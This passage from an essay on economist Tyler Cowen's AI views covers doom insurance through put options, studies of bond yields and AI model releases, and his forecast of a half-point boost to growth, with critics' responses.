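| Doom at 1 percent a year, AI crises only | 0.5% | $30 | $1,500 |
| The same, with a put that pays 300 times its cost | 0.5% | $300 | $15,000 |
| Doom at 1 percent a year, ordinary crashes included | 3% | $30 | $9,000 |
| Doom at 5 percent a year, ordinary crashes included | 5% | $30 | $15,000 |

If the put pays 300 times its cost, the break-even chance falls to 0.33 percent, and the AI crises alone would be likely enough to justify buying it. But a put that cheap normally pays off only in a far deeper crash, which fewer crises would cause.

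Money may also be worth more in a crisis, when jobs and savings are disappearing. For the first buyer in the table to break even, a dollar would have to be worth nearly seven times as much as it is now. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of what a person spends, in which case the buyer's spending would have to drop by about 60 percent. A severe depression could cut someone's spending that much, and a donor might value the money even more if a crisis made governments willing to act on safety. But the sellers of the puts might be bankrupt by then, or there might be little left to buy.

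The amount spent also matters. In 2024 Cowen recommended spending a small percentage of one's wealth. Spending $10,000 a year takes 1 percent of the wealth of someone with a million dollars, but 10 percent for a young researcher with $100,000.

Someone who puts doom at 1 percent a year can believe exactly what they say and still reasonably decide that the insurance is too expensive, so their refusal to buy it is very weak evidence of insincerity. Cowen has a better case against people who put doom at 5 percent a year or more, which is about 40 percent over a decade, and who expect things to get visibly worse first. They should either buy some protection or explain why not. Even then, a refusal may reflect a dislike of finance more than a lack of conviction, since plenty of people who know they will die never write a will. Someone who leaves a well-paid AI job over the risk, as Jacob Coxon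 did, probably gives up much more than $10,000 a year.

Buying puts doesn't prove that an investor fears an AI catastrophe. Trading in puts on CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, reached record levels in October 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI investors hedge against losses amid tech stock selloff*, but many of the investors seeking protection wanted to keep their gains from the boom.

### What interest rates can show

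Cowen's claim that market prices give no support to predictions of doom needs different evidence. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, developed the earlier essay into an academic paper. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either way, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to attract lenders. A simplified version of the standard formula is

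real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (risk aversion × expected growth)

Economists often set risk aversion at 2. One extra percentage point of expected growth then raises the interest rate by two points, while one extra point of yearly extinction risk raises it by one. Uncertainty about the future lowers the rate, because it makes people save more.

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth also brings better goods. If a dollar will buy something much better in ten years, people may want to save more, so interest rates could fall as AGI arrives.

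In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how US government bond yields moved around the release of new AI models. In the first version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, they found that long-term yields fell. A Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2025) answered the question in one word, "No". That answer follows from the simple theory, since both extreme futures should push yields up.

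The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the site Metaculus then moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later, and found that the declines came mostly with the releases that moved it earlier. No set of three or fewer releases accounts for the pattern. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or a world of such plenty that money no longer matters. The second number is twice the first because the model uses a risk aversion of 2.

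Good news about AI would be a strange reason for investors to expect less growth, and several economists have offered other explanations for the lower yields. AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, so that the people who buy safe bonds expect to be worse off. The rich may save most of their gains and put some of them into bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether lower yields mean lower growth expectations, and related work by Kung suggests that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That would fit the first explanation if open models spread the gains more widely, though other readings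 are possible.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because something about these releases moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI. They do not claim to know whether investors expect good or bad results. The answer "no" was therefore too confident, but the paper doesn't show that investors fear extinction.

Their theory also implies that the price of a put relative to a bond paying on the same date carries no information about sudden extinction, however likely investors think it is. Nobody can spend a payout after extinction, so the ratio of the two prices depends only on the futures in which investors survive. That fear could show up only in the general level of interest rates, and a 1 percent yearly risk would add just one percentage point. Ordinary worries can easily hide a change of that size. For example, the yield on 30-year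 US government bonds reached 5.38 percent on 14 September 2026, and Xinhua attributed the rise to inflation.

Interest rates are much better evidence against a rapid boom. If investors were sure that growth would soon rise from 2 to 20 percent a year, real interest rates should, by the formula, rise by 36 percentage points, and no increase close to that size has happened.

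## Why Cowen expects AI to add half a point to growth

Cowen expects AI to raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year, far less than many people in the AI industry predict. Like bond investors, he doubts that a boom is coming. He still thinks the gain would matter enormously, because he ranks long-run growth above almost everything else in his ethics.

### Growth as a moral priority

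In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen argues that a society should maximise its sustainable rate of economic growth, within limits set by human rights. Rob Wiblin questioned him about the book in September 2018, a month before it came out, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*. Cowen starts from an old problem in economics, that it is hard to call any policy better overall when nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others. He replies that a few generations of faster growth make the difference too large to dispute. If living standards in one society are three to five times those in another, he considers the richer one better, since wealth also supports longer lives, art and choice.

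The argument depends on counting future people as much as present ones. Cowen accepts that a company should discount its future cash flows, but he rejects discounting well-being. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a life 200 years from now would count for about one seventeen-thousandth of a life today. He thinks distance in time, like distance in space, doesn't make a person's welfare matter less.

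Wiblin agreed with most of this but asked why anyone should work on raising growth instead of making sure civilisation survives. Cowen answered that "sustainable" covers survival, and that growth and stability usually go together. He said countries that stay poor get conquered, and those that grow too slowly can't pay their debts or fund their science. He had cut a good deal about existential risk from earlier drafts because other books had covered it. Wiblin pointed out that plenty of people already have a financial reason to pursue growth, while few work on preventing nuclear war, so one more person can do more good there. Cowen was happy to recommend that work, but he didn't know what most people could do about nuclear war, whereas he thought most could do something for growth.

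He also conceded that if civilisation is likely to end quite soon, growth has no long future in which to compound, and maximising it is no longer the right guide. In 2018 he thought the chance of extinction within a century was extremely small. Someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent within a decade could therefore agree with all of *Stubborn Attachments* and still want to slow AI down. Cowen would probably answer that slowing down isn't feasible. He told Wiblin that taking society back to a safe, simple way of life would require brutal totalitarians, and that slamming on the brakes would send the car off a cliff.

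### What half a point amounts to

Cowen gave his forecast in an interview that Patel published in January 2025. The next month he set out his reasons in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) and called the figure "very much a guess".

An economy that grows 2 percent a year will be 1.8 times its present size in 30 years. At 2.5 percent it will be 2.1 times as large, and at 20 percent, the rate Patel asked him about, 237 times. The extra half-point therefore leaves people about 16 percent richer after 30 years than 2 percent growth would. At 2 percent, they would reach the same level about seven years later.

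That is hard to reconcile with Cowen's remark to Patel that half a point over 30 or 40 years would "transform the entire world". The claim is more plausible over a century, after which the economy would be 63 percent larger than it otherwise would be. He may also be thinking of changes that are poorly measured in output figures, such as his own example of a drug that arrives after ten years of development instead of twenty.

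### The bottlenecks

Cowen's first reason is cost disease, in which sectors with slow productivity growth become more expensive relative to the rest of the economy. A string quartet still needs four players, but it has to pay them enough that they don't leave for industries that have become more productive. Slow sectors therefore take up a growing share of the economy, and the faster AI improves everything else, the more they hold back overall growth.

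Cowen thinks the slow sectors are already about half the American economy. He guessed that government consumption was 18 percent of the economy, health care almost 20 and education 6 or 7, with non-profits making up the rest of that half. State schools are both government and education, and many hospitals are non-profits, so the categories overlap and the true share is probably lower. He expects these institutions to take perhaps 30 years to use AI well, and recommends that anyone who doubts this sit in on a university faculty senate meeting.

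Human bottlenecks also slow the sectors that do adopt AI. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, Cowen says, the limit becomes how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. This limit may not be so tight, because most drug candidates fail in trials, and an AI that picked better candidates would raise the number of approvals even if the regulator never changed. Cowen lists other obstacles that have little to do with regulation, including energy shortages and workers who hate AI. He also expects fierce political opposition once AI visibly changes how people live.

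Cowen uses the O-ring model to argue that very capable AI will often go to waste. The model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes work in which one weak contributor spoils the result. If a job has five steps, each done properly 90 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds 59 percent of the time. If AI makes four of the steps perfect and a person still does the fifth, success rises to 90 percent, and no further improvement in the AI can raise it. That is still a large gain, and the limit disappears once a machine can do the fifth step too. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the AI doesn't need to work with people.

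Cowen's remaining reason is historical. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and although he expects AI to spread faster, he thinks this history should make people more cautious about predicting a sudden take-off. American growth has also stayed close to 2 percent through wars, depressions and major inventions. Cowen admits that he can't explain this, and until someone can, he warns against confidence in any forecast far from 2 percent.

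The smoothness of growth is a puzzle, but it gives limited support to Cowen's number. If the pattern held exactly, growth would not rise, so he must already believe that AI is somewhat exceptional. There have also been larger increases. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, taking it to around 5 percent. That was twice the boost Cowen expects from AI, though he expects AI's to last for decades.

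### How much cost disease can explain

If half of an economy's spending goes to sectors growing 20 percent a year and half to sectors growing 1 percent, overall growth starts at 10.5 percent, the average of the two rates weighted by spending. It falls only if spending shifts to the slow sectors. To bring growth down to 2.5 percent, the fast sectors' share of spending would have to fall from 50 percent to about 8 percent.

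Cost disease is strongest if people want the products of both halves in fixed proportions, so that they won't buy more software, however cheap it becomes, without also buying more nursing care. Suppose productivity grows by 20 percent a year in the half that includes software and 1 percent in the half that includes nursing, and workers move to wherever they are needed. Growth then falls below 4 percent in the tenth year and reaches about 2.5 percent in the fourteenth. By then the economy has more than doubled, which would take nearly 30 years on Cowen's forecast.

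Cost disease can therefore explain why a boom would fade, but not why there would be none. Cowen's forecast also requires AI to do little for the sectors that adopt it quickly. If both halves of the economy now grow 2 percent a year and AI does nothing for the slow half, adding half a point to overall growth means adding just one point in the fast half. Software companies, banks and factories would have to go from 2 percent growth to 3. The human bottlenecks have to explain why the gain is so small, and they are the hardest part of his case to measure.

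### AI as extra workers

Patel disputed the premise of the cost-disease argument. Wages rise in slow sectors because workers are scarce, he said, but AI could give every barbershop and restaurant a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is one example of a more general problem. When one input to production becomes plentiful, the other inputs limit output more tightly, and extra amounts of the plentiful one are worth less. His example was sub-Saharan Africa, which lacks reliable clean water even though the intelligence needed to fix the problem is not scarce.

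Patel asked what would happen if the world's population doubled. Cowen wasn't sure the growth rate would change noticeably. He said Renaissance Florence had about 60,000 people and produced extraordinary art because so many things went right at the top. But he thought a much smaller population would be a disaster, because economies, like companies, can fall apart when they shrink.

Economists often assume that if the stock of buildings and machines stays fixed, output rises with the 0.6 power of labour. Doubling the workforce over ten years would then raise output by about 52 percent, adding about four points a year to growth. Adding 9 percent to the workforce over the decade would produce Cowen's half a point a year. If AI can stand in for workers and is cheap to copy, 9 percent looks very low. Cowen's defence is that AI isn't simply extra labour. He compares it to "some Star Trek technology"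 that has landed in the backyard, which people must learn to combine with everything else they do.

Extra workers would matter even more if they did research. In economist Charles Jones's growth model, technology advances slowly because there are only so many researchers, so automating research would make growth very fast. Cowen thinks the model depends too much on one factor. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that too many people rely on it. In some industries, the main limit may be that innovators need a temporary monopoly, such as a patent, to recover their costs, and more researchers wouldn't remove that limit.

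Patel also saw a tension between Cowen's forecast and progress studies, whose supporters believe that better rules for science funding could quickly raise growth. If so, it is odd for Cowen to say that billions of extra minds would hardly matter. Cowen answered that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that law, regulation and energy would get in the way. His answer is consistent if institutions are the scarcest input. But then AI and reform would each make the other more valuable, and a country that fixed its institutions could gain far more than half a point.

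### Past jumps in growth

Patel said a farmer in 2000 BC could have used the bottleneck argument to rule out the Industrial Revolution. Cowen joked that he and the farmer would agree it would take a long time. He added later that growth during the Industrial Revolution was typically about 1.5 percent a year, and that it changed the world by compounding. This is a good answer to someone who expects 20 percent growth next year, but it doesn't address the point that growth has shifted to a much higher rate before, and that people who forecast from the previous thousand years would have missed the shift.

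China is a more recent case, with decades of growth at around 10 percent. Cowen replied that it started from an income of about $200 a head. A poor country can copy existing methods, whereas a rich one has to invent new ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote long commentaries on two of the Patel interviews, suggests that AI could put rich countries in China's position. If AI quickly developed much better production methods, everyone else would be catching up, and the dispute would be about how fast people can adopt those methods.

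In 2018, Cowen sounded more open to a jump in growth. He told Wiblin that growth comes in spurts and that AI might be among the next breakthroughs, which would bring "a big period of explosive growth" and then another slowdown. He gave no figure, but he probably meant well below 20 percent a year.

### Mowshowitz and Alexander on a more capable AI

In the earlier of the two interviews Mowshowitz wrote about, Cowen and Patel mostly discussed great economists and turned to AI near the end. Mowshowitz thinks Cowen reasons well about a world in which AI stalls at roughly human ability, but poorly about one in which it keeps improving. Cowen had called 10 percent growth for decades implausible. Mowshowitz agreed that it was unlikely, but only because growth that fast would probably keep accelerating unless it hit a hard limit or ended in catastrophe. He also noticed that Cowen wanted a group of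 friendly nations to dominate AI, which suggests a technology powerful enough to determine who runs the world. That may be compatible with slow growth, since nuclear weapons changed the balance of power without doing much for growth.

Cowen recommended the commentary in his Marginal Revolution post *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024). He called it "very long, very detailed, and very good" but did not answer its criticisms there.

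After the second interview, Mowshowitz accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, named after the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do. He argued that people would find new uses for intelligence as it got cheaper, so its value need not fall as Cowen expects. He accepted that energy might be a bottleneck, but pointed out that an economy using enough AI to run short of power must already have grown a great deal. The energy point is persuasive against a forecast as low as half a point, but it doesn't justify one of 20 percent.

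In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander responds to the argument that AI adoption will be slow, without naming Cowen. He argues that computers were hard to adopt because a company needed an IT department, security experts and special software, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could do all of that itself and train the staff. If an AI could do 90 percent of knowledge jobs, he gives a 25 percent chance that it would be doing half of them in less than three years and a 50 percent chance that it would take less than ten. In the scenario he considers most likely, GDP "goes vertical" in the late 2030s and early 2040s.

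Cowen holds nearly the opposite view of capable AI. In a remark that the software company Sana quotes from its 2026 summit, he said that smarter AI is harder for people and organisations to learn to work with. His view fits organisations that can ignore an excellent plan indefinitely, such as a faculty senate, while Alexander's fits a private company whose competitors have already let AI reorganise them. Alexander also regards regulation as a very strong reason to expect delay, so they disagree most about lightly regulated businesses, where growth must stay low for Cowen's forecast to hold.

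### The forecast in 2026

AI improved a great deal after the Patel interview, but Cowen kept the same growth forecast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reported on Cowen's keynote at Sana's summit in New York in May. Cowen said that 40 to 50 percent of the economy would be very slow to adjust, and that AI would raise growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. He expected most jobs to change without mass unemployment, and thought that elite lawyers, consultants and financiers had the most status to lose. His forecast depends much more on how fast AI is adopted than on how good the models are, so better models alone give him little reason to revise it.

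In the keynote he also explained why half a point would matter to the United States, whose national debt was about $39 trillion. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a summary that calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. Cowen said the debt would settle at a manageable level with growth of 2.5 percent. If a government borrows 6 percent of output every year and inflation is 2 percent, its debt eventually settles at about 155 percent of output with annual economic growth of 2 percent, and at about 138 percent with growth of 2.5 percent.

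The improvement depends on interest rates. The standard formula implies that half a point of extra growth raises real interest rates by a full point. A government that had to refinance its debt at those rates would pay more in extra interest than it gained from growth. Cowen's argument works better if AI lowers rates or doesn't change them. Bond yields fell around the release of new models, which gives his argument some support.

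In his monograph *The Marginal Revolution*, Cowen (2026) describes a field where AI has spread quickly. He argues that machine learning is displacing the intuitive reasoning economists have relied on since the 1870s. In finance, he reports, one machine-learning model uses 360,000 factors to explain investment returns, and its pricing errors are 54.8 percent smaller than those of a classic six-factor model. Trading firms now prefer mathematicians and physicists to economists. According to Marginal Revolution (2026), Cowen wrote the 40,000-word monograph without AI but published it alongside a chatbot that can discuss it.

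Cowen says finance changed early because its data are good and the stakes are high. He expects other fields to follow more slowly, which matches his account of uneven adoption. But he also wonders whether economic intuition was ever much good, and his growth forecast rests largely on intuition. He admits that the standard growth models can't give a reliable answer about AI.

A crash in AI shares would not greatly change Cowen's view of the technology. In his summer column for The Free Press, he accepted that some AI companies might go bankrupt, but noted that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. He argued that the models would continue to exist and improve no matter who lost money on them.

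Other economists who take bottlenecks seriously now expect more growth than Cowen does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline. They call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, whereas Dario Amodei forecasts 10 to 15 percent and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts 30 percent or more. Cowen praised Alex Imas at the summit as "right about many things". Anthropic's scenarios put growth at 2.4, 5.4 and 15.4 percent, and Cowen's forecast is close to the one Anthropic calls modest.

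Cowen told Patel that he was siding with the experts and gave Charles Jones as his example, but Jones only partly agrees with him. In a 2026 paper in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, Jones agrees that tasks AI can't yet do will hold growth back, perhaps for decades. However, he thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly all of them. Jones finished the paper before starting his current leave at Anthropic in June 2026.

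In August 2026, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson said that American GDP, productivity growth and employment had yet to move significantly, according to the Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2026). This fits Cowen's forecast, since ordinary year-to-year swings in growth can easily hide half a point. It also fits Brynjolfsson's more optimistic explanation, the "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology, so the gains appear in the statistics only later.
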